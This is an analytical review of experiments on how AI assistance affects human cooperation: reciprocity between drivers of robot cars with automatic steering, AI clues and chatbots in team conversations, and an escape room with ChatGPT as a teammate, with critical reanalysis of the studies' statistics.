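In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023), Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis had 300 people drive palm-sized robot cars over the internet. Each driver saw a miniature landscape through a camera on the car. Each pair of drivers played ten rounds. The bonus for a round started at $1.50 and fell by 5 cents a second, and drivers who crashed or took more than 30 seconds earned nothing. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%.

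The main experiment had 120 pairs of drivers in four groups. The first group had only a warning when they got close to the other car. The second had automatic braking, which stopped the car once and then left the driver to decide what to do next. The third had automatic steering, which pulled the car off the road at the last moment if the driver hadn't already done so. The fourth had both automatic braking and steering.

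Half of the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which the other driver could see only while facing the sender's car. Both drivers in a pair had the same equipment and knew it. Each combination of assistance and messaging had 15 pairs. The table gives percentages of rounds.

| Assistance | One driver gave way (no messaging) | Pair took turns (no messaging) | Pair took turns (messaging) | Drivers sent a message (messaging) |
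|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% | 42.3% |
| Braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| Steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Braking and steering | Similar to braking | 5.3% | 5.3% | 17.7% |

Automatic braking made drivers give way more often, but it had no clear effect on turn-taking or crashes when they couldn't send messages. Automatic steering almost eliminated giving way. It also reduced crashes, which happened in 10.7% of rounds when drivers had neither assistance nor messaging.

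The turn-taking rates are less precise than they look because they come from only 150 rounds, ten for each of 15 pairs. A rate of 24.7% is 37 rounds, which four pairs could produce by taking turns almost throughout. A rate of 5.3% is eight rounds, which could all come from one pair. Drivers can't take turns unless someone gives way, and the fall in giving way from 34.6% to 4.7% is harder to attribute to a few unusual pairs.

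Shirado and colleagues also measured how selfishly people drove. They calculated an angle for each driver in each round:

φ = arctan(reward to other / reward to self)

The reward to self is how far the driver got per second before the cars met. The reward to the other is the distance the other car gained because this driver left the road, minus any distance it lost because this driver stayed on. The share of angles near zero, which count as pure self-interest, rose from 13.6% without assistance to 79.3% with automatic steering.

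This rise is weak evidence about people's values. Drivers got no credit for automatic swerves, so those who left the swerve to the car would usually score close to zero. With automatic steering but no messaging, 88.0% of the angles counted as self-interested, and drivers left the swerve to the car on 88.3% of occasions. When messaging was added, the figures were 70.7% and 71.0%. The figures in each pair are almost identical, so the measure mostly reflects how often people used the assistance.

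### Why nobody took turns

If both drivers go straight, automatic steering makes both cars swerve instead of crashing. Each driver then earns *b* − *c*\* instead of 0, where *c*\* is the cost of an automatic swerve. The table uses *b* = 10 and *c* = 4 from the earlier example, with different invented values of *c*\*.

| Assistance | Both go straight | You give way | Average from taking turns | Best reply to a driver going straight |
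|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 8 | Give way |
| Steering, *c*\* = 3 | 7 | 6 | 8 | Go straight |
| Steering, *c*\* = 1 | 9 | 6 | 8 | Go straight |
| Braking and steering, *c*\* = 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | Give way |

With automatic steering alone, a driver does better by going straight whatever the other driver does. Drivers no longer have to watch for signs that the other car will give way, and they have no immediate reason to give way themselves. If drivers don't watch for these signs or give way, a pair can't develop a convention of taking turns.

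Taking turns might still be worthwhile over several rounds. If *c*\* is 3, a driver who gives way loses 1 now but gains 3 if the other driver gives way in the next round. To give way first, the driver has to care enough about the next round and trust the other to reciprocate. In *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry*, Lau and Mui (2011) show mathematically that even impatient players can sustain turn-taking in ordinary chicken, but that only sufficiently patient players can do so when going straight is always better in a single round.

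Taking turns gives each driver an average of *b* − *c*/2, so it beats both going straight only if *c*\* is larger than *c*/2, half the cost of giving way. If *c*\* is 1, two drivers who both go straight earn more than two who alternate, so they have no reason to take turns.

Driving speed also made turn-taking harder. To take turns, one driver has to give way and the other has to return the favour in the next round. The first driver was more likely to give way successfully by swerving slowly and from a distance, which gave the other time to notice and go ahead. With automatic steering, people drove faster and waited longer to swerve. In 97% of cases without messaging, they hadn't swerved by the time of the warning. Even when one driver gave way, it was often too late for the other to benefit.

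Messages helped with the second step. Drivers with automatic steering rarely sent any, and the cars often passed each other before the recipient could see a message. Drivers both sent and received a message on only 5.3% of occasions. But among drivers without assistance, turn-taking rose from 5.3% to 24.7% with randomly assigned access to messaging. The spacecraft pilots who flew with Alice also talked less, but they did worse even when nobody could talk.

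Letting the drivers talk before driving might have helped more. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people each play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI chatbot. In this game, each player gains by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate. A chat before the first round raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and further chats before every round added almost nothing. Two drivers with automatic steering might likewise have agreed before setting off to take turns, if doing so was to their advantage.

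### Why braking had a different effect

Automatic braking stops the cars but leaves the drivers to decide who goes first. They still face each other on a narrow road and will crash if both push on, so they have as much reason to watch each other as before, and more time to do it. Automatic steering removes the need to decide who goes first. Shirado and colleagues describe this as the difference between supporting human decisions and replacing them.

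The cars with both kinds of assistance tested whether earnings alone explained the loss of turn-taking. These cars stopped, slowed by 75% if the driver continued, and then swerved. An automatic swerve therefore cost more than giving way, as the last row of the table above shows, so drivers could earn the most by taking turns. Drivers of these cars gave way about as often as drivers without assistance, but took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even with messaging.

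Shirado and colleagues conclude that automatic steering also weakens people's sense of having a joint problem. They may be right, but the test doesn't fully separate this effect from the effect of money. Without assistance, a driver in the example gains 6 by giving way to a car that keeps coming straight, because the alternative is a crash. With either kind of assistance, the gain is only 1. People may have seen the problem the same way but put less effort into cooperating because they had less to lose. When messaging was unavailable, drivers with automatic steering also had the same result as unassisted drivers, so the evidence for the conclusion comes only from pairs who could send messages.

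### Higher earnings without turn-taking

Drivers with automatic steering reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average and earned 12.5 cents more per round than unassisted drivers. They earned more than drivers in any other condition, including those who successfully took turns. Shirado and colleagues had predicted that automatic steering would reduce joint earnings, because both cars would leave the road and neither would use it fully. The higher earnings suggest that automatic swerves cost drivers little money, as in the example with *c*\* = 1.

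Avoiding crashes may account for much of the gain from automatic steering. Among pairs with messaging, drivers earned an average of 65.4 cents per round with automatic steering and 55.8 cents without assistance. If the unassisted drivers crashed in 11% of rounds, they averaged about 62.7 cents in rounds without a crash. Preventing those crashes would then explain about 7 cents of the 9.6-cent difference. The rest could come from driving faster.

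Shirado and colleagues assigned the cars at random, so unassisted drivers didn't choose to pay the 9.6 cents, which the researchers describe as a surcharge for the opportunity to reciprocate. Offering drivers a choice between the two cars would show whether they valued that opportunity.

People with automatic steering earned more but weren't more satisfied with their partner or their car. Drivers in general were more satisfied with partners who gave way to them. In *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) uses the term "AI-powered individualism" for the overall pattern, in which the cars avoid each other although their drivers make no attempt to coordinate.

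### After the steering assistance ended

Another experiment, with 60 more people, changed the assistance halfway through. All participants could send messages. Fifteen pairs drove without assistance for five rounds and then received automatic steering. They quickly stopped giving way, drove faster and sent fewer messages.

The other 15 pairs started with automatic steering and lost it after the fifth round. They didn't give way significantly more often than would be expected if they had kept the assistance (P = 0.826), and their driving and use of messages didn't change significantly. One possible reason is that each driver had just seen the other drive straight ahead for five rounds. A driver who expects the other to keep going straight will swerve, and if both swerve, neither finds out that the other would have given way.

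The five remaining rounds lasted at most two and a half minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would have persisted. Fifteen pairs are also too few to rule out a moderate recovery. Still, a temporary aid may keep people from forming a habit, and they may not form it as soon as the aid is gone.

### Physical and virtual cars

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025) reports an experiment with 240 people in 120 pairs. There were 15 pairs in each of eight conditions, which combined physical or virtual cars, automatic steering or none, and messaging or none. The virtual cars drove through a simple digital copy of the miniature landscape, and participants knew whether their car was physical or virtual.

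| Cars | Messaging | Crashes without steering assistance | Turn-taking without steering assistance | Turn-taking with steering assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | No | 18.7% | 15.3% | 0% |
| Virtual | Yes | 22.7% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Physical | No | 11.3% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Physical | Yes | 10.7% | 24.7% | 0% |

Automatic steering had by far the largest effect. It sharply reduced crashes and eliminated turn-taking with both physical and virtual cars, whether or not people could send messages. People crashed less with physical cars than with virtual ones. They also took turns more often with physical cars than with virtual ones if they could send messages, but less often if they couldn't. Messaging made little difference to turn-taking with virtual cars, and slightly increased crashes.

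The drivers' comments fit these results. One person with automatic steering wrote, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver". Several people who drove physical cars without automatic steering described trying to alternate so that both drivers would earn more.

The paper's conclusion that the effects of AI assistance overshadow those of realism holds for turn-taking but not for earnings. Automatic steering removed the cooperation that physical cars encouraged, but not their financial benefit. When drivers cannot message each other, the paper's statistical model puts average total earnings at $5.12 with virtual cars and no assistance. Physical cars add $1.03 and automatic steering adds $1.23. Drivers with both earn about $7.40, close to the $7.38 expected from adding the two effects.

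The results for physical cars shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the 2023 experiment. The rate of turn-taking with messaging is 24.7% in both papers, and the other figures are nearly the same. The researchers also registered the physical experiment in 2022 and the virtual one in 2023, so the later paper may include data from earlier sessions. If it does, participants weren't randomly assigned to physical or virtual cars, and differences between the two groups could have affected the comparison between car types. The comparison between automatic steering and no assistance would be more reliable, because the difference also appears within each kind of car.

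### From drivers to teammates

Both drivers wanted to avoid a crash, but each wanted the other to give way. Members of a team with a common goal have less of this conflict. The Super Mario players, for instance, earned a bonus for their joint result. If the drivers had split their earnings equally, neither would have cared who gave way. With automatic steering and *c*\* = 3, they would still have wanted exactly one car to leave the road, because their combined earnings would then be 16 rather than 14. Shared pay might therefore have preserved some coordination.

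Teams do contain smaller conflicts of this kind. Lau and Mui cite academics taking turns on a university committee and soldiers taking turns walking in front on a dangerous mission. Grueneisen and Tomasello mention the unpleasant part of a joint project. The driving experiments apply most directly to chores like these. Suppose two receptionists take turns staying late to answer the phone, and their employer installs software that answers it for them. They no longer need to take turns, and both get home earlier.

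The office loses something only if the receptionists' habit of returning favours also helped in other situations, such as when one is ill and needs the other to cover a shift. The experiments didn't test this, because the drivers had only one task and didn't know each other.

People can keep cooperating even without reciprocity. In their prisoner's dilemma experiment, Anwar and Georgalos found that people who could chat cooperated with an AI partner at least as much as people did with a human partner. But they tended to cooperate with the AI whatever it did, whereas people with a human partner returned that partner's cooperation. Because the AI was the partner, the result doesn't show how people with AI assistance would treat each other.

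Automatic steering reduced collisions, whereas the AI teammate in the Super Mario experiment increased them. The steering assistance served only to prevent collisions, while the AI teammate's task was to collect ingredients.

Both drivers always had the same assistance, but in many workplaces only some people have an AI tool. Unequal assistance could make cooperation between drivers one-sided. If only your car swerves automatically, the other driver can go straight every time and rely on your car to avoid the crash.

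## AI voices and chatbots in team conversation

Drivers with automatic steering sent each other fewer messages, even though the steering software never communicated with anyone. In other experiments, the AI joins the conversation. Most office teams coordinate by talking, so an AI that changes what people say could also change how well they work together. But people can talk differently without producing less, and most of these experiments measured conversation much more closely than team performance.

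### Clues from a "Puzzle Master"

In one of their two experiments, Riedl and colleagues put 69 people into 20 teams of three or four. Each team had 40 minutes on a video call to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. Every chest shows gems and symbols, and the team has to work out the rule behind each curse. For example, a chest has the "octopus curse" if its gems don't touch. The symbols have no standard names, so teammates need to agree on names before they can discuss the symbols quickly.

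An AI assistant called the Puzzle Master gave a spoken clue every five to seven minutes. It was really a set of recordings, so it couldn't answer questions. Half of the teams heard helpful clues, such as that the octopus curse involved the separation between the gems. The others heard useless or false ones, such as that it involved the gems' sizes. The voice was a professional actress's for half of the teams and robotic text-to-speech for the other half. Five teams heard each of the four combinations of clue type and voice.

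Using recordings makes the AI less realistic but makes its influence easier to trace. A live chatbot and a team pick up words from each other, whereas the Puzzle Master used the same words at the same times whatever the team said.

### Treating each clue as a small experiment

One team mentioned the gems seven times in the first fifteen minutes and always called them "diamonds". The first clue then included the word "gems". Before the next clue, the team mentioned them eight more times and said "gem" every time. The AI seems to have influenced the team's wording, though teammates tend to settle on shared words anyway, and this team might have dropped "diamonds" without the AI.

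Riedl and colleagues therefore compared the object in each clue with objects that the clue didn't mention, over the same few minutes. In simplified form, the calculation is

Effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Here A is the share of the team's mentions of the object in the clue that use the AI's word for it. B is the same share for the other objects, and 1 and 2 mean before and after the clue. Suppose a clue about the octopus curse raises A from 40% to 60%, while B rises from 50% to 55%. The effect is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. The five points subtracted are the team's ordinary drift towards the same vocabulary, which is common to all the objects.

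Each clue starts a new comparison within the same team, so a naturally talkative or agreeable team can't distort the result. This makes the average effect of a clue fairly reliable even with only 20 teams. Comparisons between the four kinds of assistant are much less reliable, because each kind had only five teams.

### Shared words and shared attention

On average, a clue raised the use of the AI's words for the curses by 6 percentage points. The table shows the effect for each kind of assistant, calculated from the published regression.

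| Voice | Clues | Change in use of the AI's words |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Helpful | +15 points |
| Human | Unhelpful | +11 points |
| Robotic | Helpful | +6 points |
| Robotic | Unhelpful | −1 point |

Riedl and colleagues conclude that teams resisted an unhelpful AI's words for the curses, but this was true only with the robotic voice. With the human voice, teams picked up almost as many words from bad clues as from good ones. Oddly, for less important objects, teams with unhelpful clues used the AI's words 11 points more often, while teams with helpful clues used them 16 points less often. There were only two such objects, and the AI mentioned only one of them, so this is weak evidence.

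Teams also talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned (P < 0.001). Clues are meant to direct discussion, but misleading ones use up time. The team that had dropped "diamonds" turned to a curse it hadn't discussed before and couldn't find the pattern the AI had suggested. The second clue contradicted a pattern the team was starting to see. One member suspected that the clues were meant to mislead them, and another replied, "We have to trust the Puzzle Master." The team ran out of time, though most teams fail to finish this puzzle.

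The AI influenced people who didn't trust it or see it as a teammate. Participants rated the unhelpful assistant as less trustworthy and less intelligent than the helpful one, and 77% of all participants said the AI wasn't part of their team.

### Mental models and the word "we"

The evidence on shared mental models is weaker. After the puzzle, participants rated six statements such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks", and the researchers measured how much the answers varied within each team. Teams agreed most when the unhelpful assistant had a robotic voice and least when it had a human one.

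The published statistics for this difference are inconsistent. An F of 5.5 with these sample sizes should give a P of about 0.002, but the reported P is 0.041. The test also uses the 69 people as its sample, although agreement is a property of the 20 teams. And a team whose members all say they have no strategy counts as agreeing perfectly, so high agreement may only mean that everyone knew the team was stuck.

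Pronoun use followed a similar pattern. Teams with the helpful human voice said "we" more than any other pronoun, while teams with the unhelpful human voice rarely said it. By this measure, teams with the unhelpful robotic voice were the most cohesive. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people could easily treat an obvious machine as an outsider and unite against it, but found this harder when the machine sounded like a person. The idea is plausible, but it rests on total pronoun counts from five teams of each kind, so one talkative team could change the result.

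All 20 teams had an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether teams agreed less, or felt less united, than they would have without one. Riedl and colleagues also don't report puzzle results as an outcome, so the study provides no evidence that the AI lowered performance. They expect a printed instruction sheet would probably affect people's language in much the same way. A human game master reading out the same clues might well do the same.

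### After the chatbot has gone

Teams kept using the Puzzle Master's words for several minutes between clues. The other experiment tested whether people carry a chatbot's words into a later conversation with someone who wasn't there when they used it. Riedl and colleagues had 97 people use ChatGPT to write replies to five customer complaints, such as one about films that kept buffering. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be warm and empathetic for some participants and formal for the others. Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version the participant had used. The interviewer asked how a customer service team should handle complaints and didn't ask about the AI.

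People who have just dealt with the same complaints will use many of the same words, whichever chatbot they had. So the researchers compared each thing a participant said with two chats, the participant's own and that of a random person who had used the other version, and counted the shared words. Any extra overlap with the participant's own chat should come from the chatbot's style. For example, "sorry" appeared in 35 of the empathetic chats and 3 of the formal ones, while "please" was common in both.

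On average, each utterance shared 3.00 words with the person's own chat and 2.79 with the other person's (P = 0.0185, one-sided). The result was similar when the researchers left out remarks about the AI. So the effect outlasted the chat, but it was small. The difference between the averages is one extra word in about five utterances, although Riedl and colleagues describe it as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance.

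It is also unclear whether the chatbot changed how people thought about the job. Before and after using it, participants wrote what strategies a team should adopt. Afterwards, answers from people who had used the same version were no more alike than expected by chance (P = 0.442), though the answers were short and a small effect would have been easy to miss. Nobody in this experiment worked in a team, and the researchers didn't report whether either version produced better replies to customers.

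### How Group Communication Analysis works

Shared vocabulary doesn't show whether teammates are responding to each other. Group Communication Analysis tries to measure this automatically. A computer turns each message into a list of numbers, a and b below, so that messages about similar subjects have similar lists. It then calculates how similar any two messages are:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

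The top of the fraction is large when both messages have high numbers in the same places, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. Suppose the first number stands for rope and the second for food. "Take the rope" is (1, 0), "what about food?" is (0, 1), and "we need rope and food" is (1, 1). The first two messages have a similarity of 0, and the third has a similarity of 0.71 with each. Real systems use far more numbers and learn them from large collections of text.

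Comparing messages in order gives six scores for each member of a team.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Participation | Whether someone sends more or fewer messages than an equal share |
| Overall responsivity | How closely someone's messages relate to what others have said |
| Social impact | How closely others' later messages relate to that person's |
| Internal cohesion | How closely someone's messages relate to their own earlier ones |
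| Newness | How much someone adds that nobody has said yet |
| Communication density | How much information someone conveys for the length of the message |

The method can analyse thousands of messages without relying on anyone's memory of the discussion. But it measures whether people are discussing the same subject, not whether they understand each other. "No, that won't work" may score low even though it is a direct reply, because it names no subject, while a long message that covers many subjects will score as similar to almost any other message.

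### An AI that leads the planning

Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, used this method with 179 students. They compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and an AI based on GPT-4. Each team had 20 minutes in a text chat to rank 15 items salvaged from an imagined crash, on the moon or in a frozen wilderness, by how useful they would be for survival.

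| Measure | AI | Students with an AI | Students without an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Overall responsivity | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Social impact | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Internal cohesion | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Newness | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Communication density | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A participation score of 0.07 means that the AI sent about 40% of the messages instead of an equal third. Choi and colleagues also write that its messages were nearly three times as long as the students', even though the researchers had told it to keep them short. Their results table shows the reverse, apparently because two figures are swapped. Together, the number and length of the AI's messages suggest that it wrote about two-thirds of the words in its team's chat.

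The AI used more words associated with leadership and planning than its teammates, and said "we" more than twice as often. It proposed ways to sort the items, set priorities and kept asking the others whether they agreed. But its messages repeated one another and added little new. Choi and colleagues call this pattern "socially detached", meaning active in the conversation without really engaging with others.

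The scores support only part of that description, since the AI's responsivity and social impact were about the same as the students'. Some of the repetition also served the team, because students often treated the AI as a secretary and asked it to "go over the list one more time". Such requests make its messages longer and more alike.

One of the chats illustrates detachment better. When a student used the slang word "fire" to praise the team's work, the AI explained that fire can't burn on the moon without oxygen. That reply might even score as responsive in Group Communication Analysis, because it is still about fire.

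The AI had less effect on the students. None of their six scores differed significantly between teams with and without an AI. Students used more social words when their team had an AI (12.6% of all words, compared with 9.6%). That difference is less certain than it looks, because the test treats more than 2,600 pieces of text as independent although they came from 74 teams.

Choi and colleagues also conclude from reading the chats that students left more of the reasoning to the AI. The word counts don't confirm this, since students used about as much analytical language with an AI as without one. In Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks's *Generative AI as a Teammate*, seven groups of four people brainstormed with a chatbot. Some participants handed work over to it, but most used it to extend their own ideas. With so few groups, the study suggests only that people can react to the same kind of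 tool in different ways.

The teams' rankings could be scored against the survival task's expert answers, usually by adding up how many places each item is from its correct position. In the chat about "fire", the team had put matches 14th and the portable heating unit 5th. NASA's answers for the moon version put them 15th and 13th, so these two items would add 1 + 8 = 9 points of error. Choi and colleagues don't report such scores, so the students who deferred to the AI may have produced better or worse lists than those who worked without it.

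### Students who responded less to each other

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), from the same laboratory, reports a clearer effect on the human members. The management consultant Scott Graffius describes the design in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026). Sixteen teams had two students and an AI named Clever Lamarr, and 17 had three students. Each team had 18 minutes to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue in a text chat, and received new information partway through.

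The AI again talked the most, repeated itself the most and added the least new information. But this time, students in teams with the AI responded less to one another than students in all-human teams. They also had less influence on the conversation and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. These differences appeared almost immediately. Students felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

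*Read the Room* found no such drop in responsiveness, even though it had more than twice as many teams. This may be because the two experiments measured different things. The score in *Read the Room* appears to include responses to any teammate, so a student who turned from a fellow student to the AI would keep the same score. The tasks and AI models also differed.

Some of the drop could come from having fewer humans on the team. In a team of three students, all of a student's teammates are human. Suppose instead that a team has two students and an AI, and that the AI sends 40% of the messages, as in *Read the Room*, while each student sends 30%. If students respond to their teammates in proportion to how much each one writes, only 30 out of every 70 responses, or 43%, will go to the other student, even if the students are just as interested in each other. According to Graffius, the researchers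 calculated their measures per student to reduce this problem, but the difference in group size remains. Adding teams of two students without an AI would show how much this difference matters.

The link between the AI's dominance and students' feelings is even harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't vary how much the AI talked. An AI that writes a lot may make people feel ignored, but people who already feel out of place may also write less, which gives the AI a larger share of the conversation.

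The experiment doesn't show that teams made worse decisions. Graffius notes that it had no strong measure of decision quality. A later paper from the laboratory cites it as evidence that an AI teammate can change the moral decisions a group reaches, but moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the new decisions can't be scored as worse.

### Supportive and contrarian AIs that nobody had announced

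The students could have reacted to Clever Lamarr because of what it wrote or because they knew it was an AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration*, nobody told the participants that AIs might be present. In the experiment, 905 people held ten-minute text chats in groups of three that included zero, one or two AIs. Every member, human or AI, appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The groups ranked survival items, discussed an ethical dilemma or did a creative writing task.

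Each AI member had a fixed persona. Supportive AIs encouraged others and looked for agreement, while contrarian AIs questioned and disagreed. Participants had limited ability to tell which teammates were AIs.

Contrarian AIs lowered both psychological safety (the feeling that it is safe to speak up in a group) and outside ratings of the discussion's quality. Supportive AIs improved the discussion's quality but didn't change psychological safety. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for how well people could spot the AIs, so knowing that a teammate is a machine can't be the main cause, unlike in the experiment with Alice, where a person posed as an AI.

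Groups with an AI also had fewer people, which complicates the comparison with all-human groups. Comparing the two personas avoids this problem because groups with one supportive AI and groups with one contrarian AI have the same number of people. The difference between these groups is good evidence that the AI's manner matters. Yan (2025) found a related effect among 217 university students who discussed a dilemma about a driverless car in groups of three. Students with a supportive AI made more claims that they qualified or backed with reasons than students in all-human groups did.

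A pleasant discussion may still lead to a poor decision. A teammate who objects when the group is about to leave the wrecked plane without matches may make everyone uncomfortable but save their lives. *The Social Blindspot* measured performance by having people do the task alone before and after the discussion, but its abstract doesn't report the results. Those scores would show what individuals gained from the discussion, not how well the group worked as a team.

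### One talkative AI in one short session

Graffius argues that the results of *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* mainly reflect one badly configured AI. The AI was a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with one fixed persona. The students had just met, had not agreed on roles, and had 18 minutes. A quieter or more capable AI might have done no harm, and a team with an established way of working might have found a use for it.

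The results for supportive and contrarian AIs give this objection some support, since changing the persona alone changed the discussion. How readily an AI speaks up seems to matter too. In *The New Social Image* (2026), people saw a highly competent AI that took the initiative as bossy and felt that it overshadowed the team's human leader. They saw an equally competent AI that held back more as cooperative. However, these findings describe people's impressions of the AI, not how they treated one another.

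The laboratory that ran the two student experiments has since tested a more restrained AI over a longer period. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 17 student teams work with an AI called Alex Ivy in weekly sessions of about ten minutes. Software prompted Alex to speak when, for example, the group agreed too quickly or someone fell silent, and limited it to about 30% of the turns. In nine teams, Alex questioned the group's ideas. In the other eight, it encouraged quieter members and pointed out contributions others had overlooked.

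Alex's 30% was more than an equal share, which was 25% in most teams because they had three students plus the AI. Alex exceeded its equal share by about the same proportion as the AI in *Read the Room*. Students did not want it to say less. Within each team, they tended to rate Alex as more helpful in the sessions where it wrote more.

From the start, students' replies to Alex contained less agreement and fewer social words than their replies to one another. They rated the supportive version of Alex less helpful than the questioning one in every session, and some called the supportive version a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader".

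Students' opinion of the teamwork changed more slowly. After each session, they rated how well their team combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive AI gave lower ratings than teams with the questioning AI at first, but higher ratings by the end (P = 0.015). The supportive AI would have looked like the worse choice after one session, so Nixon and colleagues warn against judging an AI teammate from a single meeting, as most other experiments in this area do.

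The change may not be due to time alone. The researchers revised both versions after the first session and relaxed their restrictions. This could have helped one version more than the other, although the researchers argue that it can't distort the comparison because both changed at once. The results also come from only four sessions, because the researchers excluded one for a technical fault and another for its much longer task instructions.

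Even if the teamwork did improve, the AI's support may not have been the reason. The teams that found Alex least helpful improved the most (r = 0.64). Nixon and colleagues suggest that students may have bonded over putting up with Alex, much as the puzzle teams with the unhelpful robotic voice seemed to unite against an outsider. The study had no all-human teams for comparison, and the ratings measured how students felt about their collaboration, not the quality of their solutions.

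## An escape room with ChatGPT as the third member

Few of the experiments on team conversation scored what the teams produced. An escape room gives a clear result, because a team either gets out in time or doesn't. Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues, in *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks* (2026), built one at the University of Pisa and ran it with 174 students between April and June 2024. Twenty teams had three people, and the other 57 had two people and an AI agent that ran on ChatGPT-4.

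Human-only teams escaped more often than mixed teams (85% compared with 67%), but some mixed teams were the fastest. Unlike in the Super Mario experiment, the agent took a human member's place from the start, so no team lost a familiar partner or a routine.

### Four puzzles in 25 minutes

Teams had to solve four puzzles in a fixed order. Solving one helped them find a slip of paper with a hint for the next, although they could also come across the slips by searching the room.

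They started with seven anagrams. Six were of sports, and the seventh was of the Italian word for "table", which showed where to find the first hint. Next they had to work out the password to a bandits' hideout. In an English version of this kind of riddle, the reply to "twelve" is six and the reply to "six" is three. The rule is to count the letters, although halving the number also fits both examples, so the reply to "ten" is three. The third puzzle was to recognise Nicosia, the divided capital of Cyprus, from a photograph. Finally, they had to find the combination to a locked dictionary from clues about which digits were right.

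Every participant received an €11 voucher for a university T-shirt regardless of the result, and the fastest team in every 25 also won hoodies. Escaping more slowly earned nothing extra, so a team that had fallen far behind had no financial reason to keep trying.

### Talking to the agent

Each player wore a microphone. When a player spoke to the agent, software turned the speech into text and sent it to ChatGPT-4. The reply came back in a synthetic voice and as text on the team's shared screen. The researchers instructed the model to act as a kind and cooperative participant and to ask questions if necessary. It couldn't search the web.

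The model apparently received only transcribed speech, so players had to describe a puzzle before it could help, and they could describe it wrongly. One player told the agent that 809, 752 and 513 each had a black dot (a right digit in the right place), that 830 had a white dot (a right digit in the wrong place) and that 954 had nothing. No code fits all five clues as described. If 830 had two white dots, the answer is 703. The player probably saw two and mentioned only that there was white, in which case even perfect reasoning couldn't have found the code.

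Players in mixed teams sent the agent two or three messages each on average, or about five to seven per team. They used it more as an occasional source of help than as a third player.

### Could the gap be chance?

| Team | Number of teams | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Two people and a box | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Two people and an avatar | 23 | 13 (57%) |
| Two people and a robot | 18 | 14 (78%) |
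| All mixed teams | 57 | 38 (67%) |

A standard test divides the gap between two proportions by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two escape rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of teams, and p is the escape rate for all 77 teams, 55/77 or 0.714. The gap is 0.183 and the denominator is 0.117, so z is about 1.6. If the AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 12% of the time. The data are compatible with mixed teams being anywhere from slightly more likely to escape to 38 percentage points less likely.

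An earlier version of the paper, Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues (2024), reports the same P of 0.12. It also reports a P of 0.04 for human-only teams against teams with the avatar, but this is one of several comparisons, and correcting for the three kinds of agent by multiplying by three raises it to 0.12. The 2026 version omits these tests because the groups are too small for them to be informative. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about 80 teams of each kind.

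The number of teams with recorded answers at each puzzle shows where they got stuck.

| Stage | Human-only teams | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Started the anagrams | 20 | 57 |
| Reached the password | 20 (100%) | 54 (95%) |
| Reached the photograph | 18 (90%) | 51 (89%) |
| Reached the code | 18 (90%) | 43 (75%) |
| Escaped | 17 (85%) | 38 (67%) |

Most of the gap arose at the photograph of Nicosia, where eight of the 51 mixed teams ran out of time and none of the 18 human-only teams did. ChatGPT couldn't see the photograph, so it was a poor replacement for a third person who might have recognised the city. But the difference could also be due to chance (P is about 0.10), and some of the eight teams may have reached the photograph late because the password had delayed them.

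### A fast start

The table gives average times in seconds. The totals for all teams count each failed team as having used the full 1,500 seconds.

| Puzzle | All human-only teams | All mixed teams | Human-only teams that escaped | Mixed teams that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | 400 | 249 | 373 | 214 |
| Password | 171 | 268 | 170 | 223 |
| Photograph | 290 | 233 | 289 | 220 |
| Code | 329 | 323 | 329 | 323 |
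| Total | 1,211 | 1,153 | 1,161 | 980 |

Mixed teams solved the anagrams two and a half minutes faster than human-only teams, the only time difference that remains significant after correction for the number of tests. Among teams that escaped, mixed teams finished 182 seconds sooner, and the anagrams account for 159 of those seconds.

Cominelli and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank in later puzzles partly because weaker teams had dropped out. Dropout can't explain why mixed teams were slower at the password. Only three teams had dropped out by then, all of them mixed, which should have made the remaining mixed teams look faster. The teams that escaped, which completed every puzzle, also show the same reversal.

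The type of puzzle is a better explanation. Anagrams suit a language model because they are about words, as Cominelli and colleagues also point out. The password puzzle has a tempting wrong answer, and an agent that recommended halving the number would have slowed its team down, but the paper doesn't report what the agents recommended.

Comparing only the teams that escaped makes the AI look more helpful than it was, because it leaves out the slowest third of the mixed teams but only the slowest 15% of the human-only teams.

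### Fewer errors, but not for every team

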